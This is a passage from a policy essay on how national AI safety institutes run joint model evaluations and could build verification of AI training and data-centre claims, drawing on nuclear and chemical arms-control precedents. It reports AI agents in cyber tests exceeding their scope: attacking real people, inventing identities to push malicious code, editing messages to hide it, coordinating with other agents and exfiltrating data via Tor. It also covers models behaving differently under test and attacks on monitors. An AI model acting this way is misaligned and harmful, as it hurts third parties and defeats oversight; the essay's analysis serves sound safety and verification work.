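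In the later exercises, one institute usually ran the main tests and the others examined the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the second exercise that tested safeguards. Singapore gave two models harmful or suspicious requests in ten languages, and a third model judged whether the responses were acceptable. People then marked the same responses. Overall, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

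Japan and Australia also reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests to try to repeat the results, using slightly different hardware and software to run the models. The exercise's main findings don't include how closely the scores matched. Singapore's own repeat runs in English and Japanese were close enough that the team used a single run per language for the published results.

The marking caused more disagreement. In six of the ten languages, the judge model and the human markers disagreed on more than 5% of responses, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The judge model often accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even though harmful advice followed.

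Some disagreements had no answer that was correct everywhere. The Canadian team marked the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poetry, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

Agents were harder to grade. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger model behaved safely in 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks on average, and the smaller one in 23%. Depending on the language, one judge model's verdicts differed from human ones on 15–36% of the tasks, and the other's on 23–41%. A 25% disagreement rate would mean errors on 39 of the 156 tasks. If all those errors were too lenient, a pass rate of 46% would be reported as 71%. Some errors cancel out, but both judges tended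 to be too lenient.

Luck also had a large effect. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. On the easier of the two sets, which had 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 of them on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 39. If a model solves a puzzle half the time, two institutes that each try it once will disagree half the time:

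chance of disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%

The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts, but ten attempts reduced it only slightly more than five.

Three institutes ran those puzzles from a shared starting set-up. This could have shown how much results differ between institutes, but each institute changed different settings to see what affected the scores. The main statistical analysis included the model, benchmark, temperature, prompts, tools and number of tokens, but not which institute had run the test.

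### Inspect and other shared tools

The first exercise used two testing platforms, partly to see how well they worked together. These were Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from Singapore, and Inspect, which AISI released as free software in April 2024. A tester gives Inspect the tasks, the model's instructions and tools, and a scoring method. Inspect then queries the model, handles errors and keeps a log that another team can read step by step.

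Members used Inspect for all the cybersecurity tests in the second exercise and agreed on their prompts before they started. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review faster than in the first exercise and saved members from having to reconcile different logs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, now use Inspect.

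AISI has built and released more tools around it, including dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for sandboxes, and Inspect Scout, which searches transcripts. In June 2026 it published parts of its research system as an "Engineering Playbook". An institute with few engineers can therefore start from the software that AISI itself uses.

A shared log makes mistakes much easier to find, but it isn't enough to detect careful deception. Whoever runs the test controls the log and could edit it, and the log records only the name of the model that answered. Institutes could make later edits detectable with little effort by exchanging a commitment to each log as soon as the run ends. Linking the log to a particular set of weights would require the enclaves or proofs described earlier.

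### Can an institute contain what it tests?

A developer that gives an institute a powerful model without its usual safeguards needs to know that the institute can control it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute partly failed to control Mythos 5 in July 2026, during cyber tests that led to the model attacking real people and organisations.

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents try to break into them. It used seven models in 122 runs and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run.

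In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. A maintainer refused the change. Another agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used them.

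These actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and told GitHub and the other people affected before publishing a detailed account.

The fast response and the openness count in AISI's favour. The agents also didn't break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. But the incident went on for up to three days, and AISI discovered it through general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had also misconfigured some tasks, so that going beyond the intended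 scope appeared to the agents to be the only way to succeed. AISI says that in several cases, people outside the institute narrowly prevented the worst outcomes by being careful.

AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also began to audit its earlier evaluations and said it would ask METR for an independent review. By October 1 it had made some of the security changes but said more work remained. The need for these measures is growing, since AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of attack in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

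An experiment from April 2026 gives some evidence about whether AISI could protect a developer's secrets, which the incident doesn't. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform to see what the agent could learn. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent under test might learn just as much from a sandbox that held a developer's confidential files.

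Reruns in a closed cluster would be easier to contain than these cyber tests because the reruns need no internet connection. The remaining risk is that someone steals the weights or the data from the cluster, and there is little published information on how well any institute would prevent that.

### How much of this is verification?

Almost all of the institutes' public work is evaluation. The three joint exercises, the February consensus and the July guidance all concern the behaviour of finished models. None deals with checking a training run, counting chips or finding out what a data centre is doing. AISI's public list has nearly 100 posts up to late October 2026, and none of their titles mentions those subjects either. Such work could still be happening in secret, or elsewhere in the same governments.

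The institutes can already provide part of the evidence needed to check the safety-test claim. An institute that runs the test itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's score, and it can test the released model again later. If the new results are very different, it has good reason to ask whether the weights have changed. Similar results are weaker evidence that the weights are the same, because a small change might affect only behaviour the test doesn't measure. The institutes have shown no comparable ability to check the training claim or the data-centre claim.

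The institutes do have skills that would carry over to verification. AISI's staff have attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents, which is good preparation for attacking taps, meters and closed clusters. In their reruns, Japan and Australia dealt with differences between machines that arise even when nobody is cheating. The same differences complicate recomputation, though a verifier would have to compare results token by token.

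The EU AI Office has the clearest legal reason to learn how to verify training compute. To apply the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, it has to know how much compute a training run used, and the developer holds that figure. The office can demand the developer's records, but to verify them it would need the chip counts, meters and reruns that the institutes haven't yet tried together.

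## How could the institutes build verification capacity jointly?

A joint programme would start with very few people. IFP's optimistic count was barely 50 people working on verification technology worldwide. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that only about 15 engineers were working on it full time, across fewer than a dozen projects. Fewer than three of those projects had more than five full-time staff.

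The two counts probably differ because they measure different things. IFP doesn't define "working on it", so the 50 people could include policy researchers and engineers who spend a day a week on the subject. The field's boundary is also unclear. Milton was thinking of tools for international coordination, so he might leave out the team behind FlashProve, whose main aim was to protect customers. Neither source publishes a list of names, and the figures may not be fully independent because IFP thanks Milton for commenting on its report.

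Milton estimates that total spending on this kind of engineering is under £15 million, possibly as little as £5 million. He runs Amodo, the Sheffield company building the pilot with network taps, and admits to "talking our own book". A low estimate helps his case because it makes a £10 million government project look world-leading. But he is one of the few people in a position to know, and nobody has published a higher figure for the same narrow field.

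If these numbers are even roughly right, small contributions would matter a lot. If ten Network members each hired three engineers, they would triple Milton's count. Finding those engineers may be harder than funding them. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* lists the skills in short supply, including custom chip configuration, data-centre networking, cryptography and experience with the very fast hardware that financial traders use. Few people with these skills work for governments, and banks pay them more than governments do.

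### From a claim to a specification

The institutes would first need to agree on which claims to check. IFP suggests several rules for mock agreements, such as allowing inference but not pre-training, banning the use of particular weights, or banning questions about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It also suggests allowing reinforcement learning only to make models better aligned with human wishes, but warns that this rule may be impossible to verify even in principle.

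Engineers need more detail than a rule of this kind provides. Take the data-centre claim, that a site only runs an approved model. A usable specification might ask for a 95% chance of detecting any training job that occupies 1% of the chips for a day, with no more than one false alarm a year. At a site with 10,000 chips, such a job would use 100 chips for 24 hours:

100 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

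The fine-tuning run in the earlier example took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a developer could do five such runs without reaching the limit. Governments would have to decide whether this matters before the engineers chose their sensors, because a stricter limit might require a meter on every chip instead of one on every rack.

### Shared hardware, and people paid to break it

Verification engineers need expensive machines they can take apart. According to IFP, one modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a complete rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. If ten institutes split the cost of a $30 million cluster, each would pay $3 million, about the price of a single rack. IFP would rather have AI companies and cloud providers lend the equipment. Early work could also use a much smaller setup, since participants at the workshop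 on the data-centre lie detector thought a fairly realistic demonstration could use off-the-shelf parts.

Lucid Computing's H100 testbed is already in use. A government, which Amodo doesn't name, pays for the red team that attacks the equipment to find weaknesses. Letting the red team control the tests and publish the results is better than the usual arrangement, in which a company chooses the attacks on its own product and can withhold the successful ones. The testbed would be even more useful if institutes from several countries took turns attacking it, because each would learn which weaknesses to look for in equipment that others built.

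The simpler of the two kinds of prize IFP proposes would pay anyone who solves a well-defined problem, such as using a chip's power use to tell training from inference when the operator is trying to disguise the workload. Contestants would use their own hardware, so the organisers would need only money and a judge. ZPrize, an industry contest that paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs, is a good precedent. Average improvements ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, and one category improved by up to 150-fold. American law has allowed federal agencies to run such contests with private money since 2010.

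Prize targets can go out of date quickly. In August, IFP considered the overhead of proving AI workloads unacceptably high and listed reducing it as a promising target. FlashProve cut that overhead sharply in November, so a new prize would do more good if it targeted the harder problem of proving the backward pass of training.

The larger contest would give each team a cluster of less than a megawatt and have the teams make mock agreements with one another about how to use them. Lucid is among those developing the idea, which IFP sets out roughly as follows:

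1. AI companies and governments say what kinds of agreement they might one day want.
2. Teams, which could include national AI institutes, submit designs for a verification system. Judges look for flaws on paper and choose the best.
3. Each chosen team gets a cluster and runs real training or inference on it.
4. The teams agree on a rule, and may install monitoring equipment on one another's clusters if both sides consent.
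5. Prizes go to teams that break the rule without being caught, and to teams that prove another team broke it.

The review on paper matters because some attacks, such as an intelligence service blackmailing a technician, would be illegal or impractical to rehearse. IFP also expects that no mock contest could match the best attacks a major government would make on a real agreement.

The prizes would need careful design to produce useful information about false alarms. If every team cheats in every round, nobody learns how often the equipment accuses an honest operator. The organisers could instead give each team a sealed instruction to cheat or comply, chosen at random. They would also have to penalise false accusations. A team that wins P for a correct accusation and loses L for a wrong one gains on average by accusing whenever its confidence is above

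L ÷ (L + P)

If the penalty for a wrong accusation equaled the prize for a correct one, teams would have an incentive to accuse one another whenever they were more than 50% sure. To make them wait until they were 95% sure, the penalty would have to be 19 times the prize. IFP would require proof of a violation, which should discourage guessing, but it doesn't specify how strong the proof must be.

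### A pilot data centre and common standards

Verification methods that work separately may not work together. For example, a network tap may slow the traffic that a power meter relies on to recognise inference, and a closed cluster may run a different software version from the site it is checking. IFP therefore wants a pilot data centre in which every method runs together on real workloads at an acceptable cost. It expects to need a series of pilots before one is complete, with intelligence agencies among those attacking them.

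The verifiable data centre would be a separate building from the highly secure one that IFP also recommends for protecting model weights. Verification equipment gives thieves and disloyal staff more places to attack, so a site can't be both as easy to check and as secure as possible. IFP cites RAND's estimate that a secure inference centre would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at commercial scale. It gives no price for the verifiable data centre.

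Common standards would let an institute use evidence from equipment it didn't build. They could cover the format of a tap's records, how an operator commits to its weights, how to make a reference recording of permitted work, and the tests a meter must pass. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service, which certifies laboratories, could approve private firms that evaluate AI. It could also approve firms that install meters. Standards would have to allow for new methods, though. If governments had written detailed rules for proving inference in 2025, they would have based them on systems far slower than FlashProve.

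### Who would run it?

IFP would give most of this work to a new AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), led jointly by CAISI and industry. AIVEC would choose the claims to verify and set deadlines for the tools. It would also award grants, coordinate the testbeds, prizes and pilot data centre, and advise American diplomats on what could realistically be verified under an agreement. Two American research funders, DARPA for defence and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for basic science, would run their own programmes alongside it. The NSF wouldn't need new money from Congress, because it has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for a scheme that could fund such work.

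A charity could run AIVEC alone, but IFP thinks the US government will probably have to take part. Rival AI companies may not cooperate closely unless the government leads, and only governments know which claims a future treaty would depend on. Involving the government from the start would also make the tools seem more viable.

The proposal is mainly American. It includes foreign institutes as possible teams in the contest, and IFP's separate recommendation to the Network is much less detailed. Besides the joint work on verification, IFP recommends that members agree on how to manage the risks of automated AI research, and then promote the results in larger international groups. The recommendation includes no budget, lead institute or deadline. The Network would have to settle those first if it took up the recommendation, and would probably borrow AIVEC's design.

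Milton wants Britain to start with a verification team inside AISI. Before funding anyone, the institute could review existing pilots such as Amodo's and try to disguise training as inference on them. It would then ask Anthropic and OpenAI which tools they most need, award early grants, and host joint experiments with companies and other governments. The National Cyber Security Centre would help with attacks that need a state's skills. Milton suggests using data centres in the government's AI Growth Zones and the national supercomputer Isambard as test sites, and holding the first international experiments in 2027.

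Reviewing Amodo's pilot is a sensible first step, because it would cost little and would give government staff practical experience before they had to choose what to buy. The review would suit Amodo, but AISI could avoid favouring one company by inviting several to submit equipment and publishing the same tests for all.

Grants are more contentious. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop a research agenda on verification or another neglected subject with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, and to lend ARIA technical staff. But they warn AISI against becoming a research funder, because its specialists are scarce and should focus on work only they can do. That seems right, and ARIA could handle the grants while AISI's engineers try to break what the grants produce.

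### What governments have done since August 2026

Britain has given the clearest response so far. Milton addressed his proposals to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan told Parliament on October 12 that managing AI risks may increasingly depend on independent verification of claims about how companies develop and run their systems. He promised to "explore" how Britain's hardware expertise could help. The same day, the Cabinet Office promised details of support for British verification work "in the coming months" in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

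On October 24, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and technical standards. Its description of this funding doesn't mention verification, so it isn't clear whether any of the money is meant for that. The sum is eight times Milton's upper estimate of everything the world has spent on verification engineering, so even a tenth of it would greatly expand the field. The announcement also includes new investment in chip design in Edinburgh, which might produce some of the engineers that verification needs.

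AISI's immediate plans concern standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it will work with developers on shared practices that could later inform formal standards, but that it isn't trying to impose requirements. The post calls its American partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI. A day later, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers information sharing, technical standards and possible staff exchanges. Staff exchanges could be a cheap way to spread verification skills, though the two governments presented them as part of their evaluation work.

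One government has publicly endorsed the idea and has funds it could use, but it has not yet announced a verification team, a test site or a joint experiment. A government is also paying for the attackers at Lucid's testbed, which is a smaller but more practical commitment.

### Two governments measure each other's bombs

Supporters of joint experiments often cite one that the United States and the Soviet Union ran in 1988. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US didn't ratify it for 16 years, largely because of disputes about how to measure an explosion. The Soviet government preferred seismology, which works from a distance. The US government wanted a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, faster for a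 bigger explosion, and electrical pulses show how fast the cable is getting shorter.

Under the Joint Verification Experiment, each side took its instruments to the other's test site. The first explosion was in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on September 14. The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

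The experiment helped with a technical dispute that had become political. The rock beneath Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the rock beneath Semipalatinsk, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. Seismologists put the difference at roughly 0.35 of a magnitude unit. Magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of

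10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.9

Without a correction for geology, a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. American officials made a correction but argued for years about how large it should be, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Measuring a Soviet explosion from close by gave both sides a reference point for the distant readings.

Something similar could easily happen with AI, because software packages can differ enough to look suspicious even when no one is cheating, as the DiFR tests showed. A verifier that had tested only its own country's chips and software might mistake such a difference for cheating. Joint trials would let each side collect readings from the other's equipment in honest use before an accusation depended on them.

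The 1988 teams also had to protect secrets. A cable near a bomb can pick up an electromagnetic pulse that reveals something about the design, so the 1990 protocol allowed the host to install devices that blocked that part of the signal. It also required the visitors to bring two identical sets of equipment, and the host chose which set they would use and could inspect the other. Verifiers could use the same two-set procedure for network taps.

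The analogy is limited because both governments were measuring a single physical quantity, and the host had no reason to disguise an explosion it had agreed to let the visitors measure. An AI operator can alter its software to produce misleading meter readings, and will have new chips within a year or two. A successful AI experiment would therefore need hosts who really tried to cheat, and it would need repeating for each generation of hardware. Private companies also own most of the data centres, so two governments couldn't arrange the visits alone.

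### Twenty years of practice with earthquakes

Seismologists from many countries spent two decades preparing to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests. Governments negotiating disarmament in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, at Sweden's suggestion. The group held three large trials, using the world's daily earthquakes as practice.

In the first trial, in 1984, 37 countries exchanged short summaries of what their stations had recorded. The summaries didn't contain enough detail for other analysts to check a doubtful event, so in the second trial, in 1991, the participants shared full recordings from 60 stations in 34 countries. Four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, processed the same data in parallel. Reconciling their results took a lot of work, and the experts switched to a single international centre for the third trial, which began in January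 1995. Countries could still do their own analysis from the shared data. Diplomats finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and based its monitoring system on that design.

AI institutes learned part of this lesson in their first joint exercise, when they needed each other's code and logs to explain why their scores differed. The seismic trials suggest going further by keeping readings from meters and taps in a shared store, so that every member can analyse them for itself.

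Private scientists also helped the process. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The Soviet authorities had the instruments switched off during nuclear tests, so the stations couldn't detect a violation. But the project showed, two years before the official experiment, that Americans could work near a secret site. Amodo or Lucid might be able to arrange a small trial with a foreign university while governments are still negotiating.

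Countries developing seismic monitoring for nuclear tests had a source of shared test data that AI institutes lack. Earthquakes occur naturally and often, and they can be detected from abroad, so every country could contribute data without letting anybody in. An AI workload leaves almost no trace outside the building, and no operator publishes examples of real cheating, so institutes would have to make their own test data on hardware they control. Good verification tools also don't guarantee that a treaty will take effect. The nuclear test-ban treaty has never entered into force, although its monitoring network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced.

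### A non-nuclear state inspects a warhead

Norway has no nuclear weapons, but from 2007 it worked with Britain on how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead. The problem was similar to testing a secret AI model. Inspectors need to know that a sealed container holds a warhead, but the host can't let them learn how the warhead works. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others build nuclear weapons.

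Britain and Norway designed an information barrier, a detector that measures radiation from a warhead's container, keeps the measurements inside the device, and shows only a green or red light. They tested the whole inspection in Norway in 2009, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed state and the British playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A harmless cobalt-60 source stood in for the warhead's radioactive material. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, Norwegian inspectors had to work under the security rules of a mock weapons site.

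By swapping roles, each side learned what the other would find unacceptable. The work also showed that a country without the secret technology could help design the inspection and the equipment. Both countries had to examine the information barrier, because the host needed to be sure that it leaked nothing and the inspectors needed to be sure that it wasn't rigged. Simple, cheap electronics were therefore a better choice than the best detector available.

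A green light meant only that the container was emitting the expected kind of radiation. The inspectors still had to trust that the object they first saw was a real weapon and then track it through every room. A sealed AI test has the same gap, since it can confirm a model's fingerprint but not that the developer handed over its best model. AI is also harder to verify because an operator can copy a model in minutes and alter it overnight, whereas a warhead stays in one place and its radiation doesn't change.

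Milton recalls that between 1988 and 1990 Britain held a series of mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites, to test whether a host could prove compliance without revealing confidential information. An institute could run a similar exercise at a government data centre next month, without needing another country's agreement.

### How chemical laboratories earn trust

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) needs laboratories whose results its 193 member states will believe, so it holds proficiency tests, normally twice a year. Each laboratory receives samples, such as soil or water, that may contain traces of chemicals related to weapons, and has 15 days to identify any such chemicals. It must support each finding with at least two analytical techniques. One laboratory prepares the samples and another marks the reports.

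To become and remain an OPCW designated laboratory, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and a B in its three most recent tests. It fails a test if it names a relevant chemical that wasn't in the sample, because a false accusation of using chemical weapons could have terrible consequences. When inspectors bring back a real sample, the OPCW divides it between at least two designated laboratories and includes blank and control samples, so that the laboratories don't know which is which.

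Under this system, governments don't have to trust a particular country, because laboratories in China, Russia, the United States and many smaller states have all passed the same tests. A similar system would suit the Network well, because members could earn the right to check claims by demonstrating skill, whatever their budget or alliances.

AI models are harder to use as test samples than chemicals are. A chemist can divide a soil sample and post it to laboratories in two countries, but a developer won't send its model weights abroad. A model may also change its behaviour when it is being tested, which a chemical doesn't do. Proficiency tests would therefore work best for physical measurements, such as recognising AI training from a record of electrical current, and for finding an altered segment in the training run of a small public model. These tests could show that a laboratory is competent,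 but they wouldn't give it access to a secret model.

### A sketch of who could do what

The idea of dividing the work is almost as old as the institutes. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site around the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024, suggested that countries might specialise by region or subject. It also warned that differences in countries' legal powers, technical skill and handling of secrets could make this difficult. The allocation below sketches how specialisation might work for verification, but no institute has agreed to it.

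| Job | What it requires | A possible candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prototypes | Experienced hackers and security clearances | UK AISI with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Calibrate meters | A measurement laboratory | CAISI through NIST, or France |
| Prepare blind tests | A few racks, and staff who can keep the answers secret | Australia or Singapore |
| Host trials | A willing data-centre owner and legal access for foreign inspectors | Any member |
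| Run the third cluster in a rerun | Hardware that the host country has vetted, and the trust of both rivals | A country outside the rivalry |

Most of these jobs don't require a frontier AI company. Countries without one may have an advantage, because they have no national champion to protect or leading model to hide. Their data centres may also matter, because a host government can require access to a building on its own territory even if the customer's government would refuse. According to IFP, for example, the White House says that a Chinese company trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

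Blind comparison tests would probably be the best place to start. An institute with a small cluster could record 30 sealed cases, some containing only permitted inference and others containing training hidden among it. It would publish a commitment to the answers and send the recordings to every participating laboratory. Each laboratory would return its verdicts before the institute revealed the answers.

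A test of 30 cases would separate good laboratories from poor ones fairly well. A laboratory that is right 95% of the time has a 21% chance of getting all 30 correct, compared with 74% for one that is right 99% of the time and about one in a billion for one that guesses at random. Measuring false alarms would take more cases. By the usual rule of thumb, a laboratory would have to pass 300 honest cases without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. Most of these tests could run automatically, because a recording of electrical current is easy to copy and contains no model weights.

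Institutes could later add attacks, in which a red team in one country records a disguised training run and laboratories elsewhere try to find it. The organisers should publish old cases for newcomers to practise on, but hold back new ones for each round, as the OPCW does with its samples.

### Build quickly, or build together?

IFP concedes that American involvement might make other governments trust the tools less. Ideally, it writes, several governments would help develop them or at least be able to follow the work. It still concludes that setting up quickly is probably more important than international support, because the technology may be needed soon.

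The institutes have good reason to worry about speed. The Network took 20 months from its first meeting to publish its first guidance document, which covered automated tests, a relatively uncontroversial subject. The seismologists took 20 years. Each year of delay also makes verification harder, because better algorithms let a cheat do the same training with fewer chips.

Project Vela, which IFP offers as a model for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is an encouraging example of a country building alone. The agency started Vela in 1959 to detect nuclear explosions, and launched the first pair of satellites a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force in October 1963. Because the satellites worked from space and needed no permission, they are a good precedent for the intelligence methods that IFP also recommends for finding undeclared chips. A meter inside a foreign data centre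 is different, because the host has to let it in and believe that it does nothing but measure. The doubts that China and the United States have about each other's equipment would apply from the first day.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose one country can build a working system in two years, while a group of countries would need three. If other governments accept the finished system with probability q, and otherwise spend two more years building their own, the average wait is

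2 + 2 × (1 − q) years

Building alone is then faster only if q is above 50%, which may be true among close allies but is much less likely between rivals.

The first country could also publish its designs during development and invite other institutes to attack each prototype. If this halved the time a doubtful government needed to build its own version, the average wait would be 2 + (1 − q) years, which is never more than three. Open national development would then be at least as fast as a fully joint programme, however little the other governments trusted the result. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as openness saves the second builder enough time.

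Publishing the designs would also help anyone who wanted to defeat them. This matters little for equipment that sits in the other side's data centre, since a capable government would take it apart anyway. Publishing methods that work from a distance would do more harm, and intelligence agencies would want to keep those secret.

The institutes have to settle some things jointly from the beginning, including the list of claims, the format of the records and the tests that equipment must pass. This work needs a few dozen people and some meetings, not a shared laboratory, so it needn't delay the engineers. If the United States or Britain set these standards alone, other governments might later have to choose between accepting standards they had no part in writing and starting again.

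A first joint trial could also happen much sooner than a finished system. The 1988 experiment used a method that American engineers had developed on their own, and the Soviet Union accepted it after measuring explosions alongside them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and Milton wants verification on the agenda of the AI summit in Geneva the same year. Either meeting would give governments a deadline for setting up a trial with one rack, two teams of inspectors and an operator instructed to cheat.

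## What stops governments from sharing the means of verification?

Even a trial with a single rack would need several permissions. A developer would have to lend a model, the developer's government would have to let foreigners near it, and security staff would have to accept unfamiliar equipment in the building. Lawyers would have to decide whether the visit broke export law. Any of them could refuse. In autumn 2026, a government refused access to a close ally's institute.

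### The White House asks for the first look

Several months earlier, the US government had begun to control who could use the best American models. In June 2026 it put temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models until the government lifted the restrictions.

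The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) described the result as a shift of power from the AI companies to the government.

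On September 1, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and offered it only to American organisations. Business Matters reports that Anthropic had never before released a model without first submitting it to Britain's AISI. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra, which came out the same week. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

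On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted the first review "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the practical aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed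 Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

The request also fitted President Trump's general attitude. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that he had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening its stance on international AI safety work. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied in private. None of these reports gives the administration's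 own reason for the change. AISI's December report on monitoring, described earlier, includes results for a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2, which suggests that Anthropic resumed early access.

The gap may have been longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1, which came out 40 days before the reversal. Butcher and Kommersant both attribute that to the White House's request, but the dates only fit if the White House made the request, or something like it, weeks before Politico heard about it. The official's remark about a standing policy suggests it may have.

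The US has some reason to want the first look. A model that is very good at finding security flaws could help someone attack American networks, and each additional tester is another place from which the model might leak. These are reasons for a short, fixed head start, but nobody published a deadline. AISI was waiting for the US to complete its tests, and outsiders couldn't tell what those tests involved. The White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

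An institute with voluntary access needs permission from both the company and the company's government. Britain could make early access a legal condition of selling a model in the country, but an American company would still need Washington's permission. If Washington ordered the company to withhold access, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. The EU AI Office would have the same difficulty despite its legal powers.

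Losing access would do more damage to verification than to safety testing. An institute that misses a pre-release test can often test the public version a few weeks later, although people are already using it by then. But an inspector who misses a training run may never be able to check it, because the developer may not have kept the records. A government is also most likely to withhold access to the models it considers most powerful, which are the ones other governments most need to check.

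The best remedy is to agree on the terms of access in writing beforehand. The US and UK could agree that American agencies get two weeks of exclusive access to a new model, and that AISI then gets access automatically unless a named official objects in writing. Testers could also work at an American site or through a sealed machine, so that the model never leaves the country. A treaty would have to make governments responsible for providing access, because a company can't promise something its government may forbid.

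### Sharing answers instead of secrets

Governments have good reasons to keep some findings from one another. A report on a model's hacking ability may describe an unrepaired flaw in a power grid, and a report on its biological knowledge may contain part of the instructions for making a biological weapon. Staff need a security clearance to read such material, and governments rarely clear foreigners. Four of the Network's ten members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and have long-established ways to exchange secrets. The others would need separate arrangements. An institute that receives a classified finding usually needs the originating agency's consent to pass it on.

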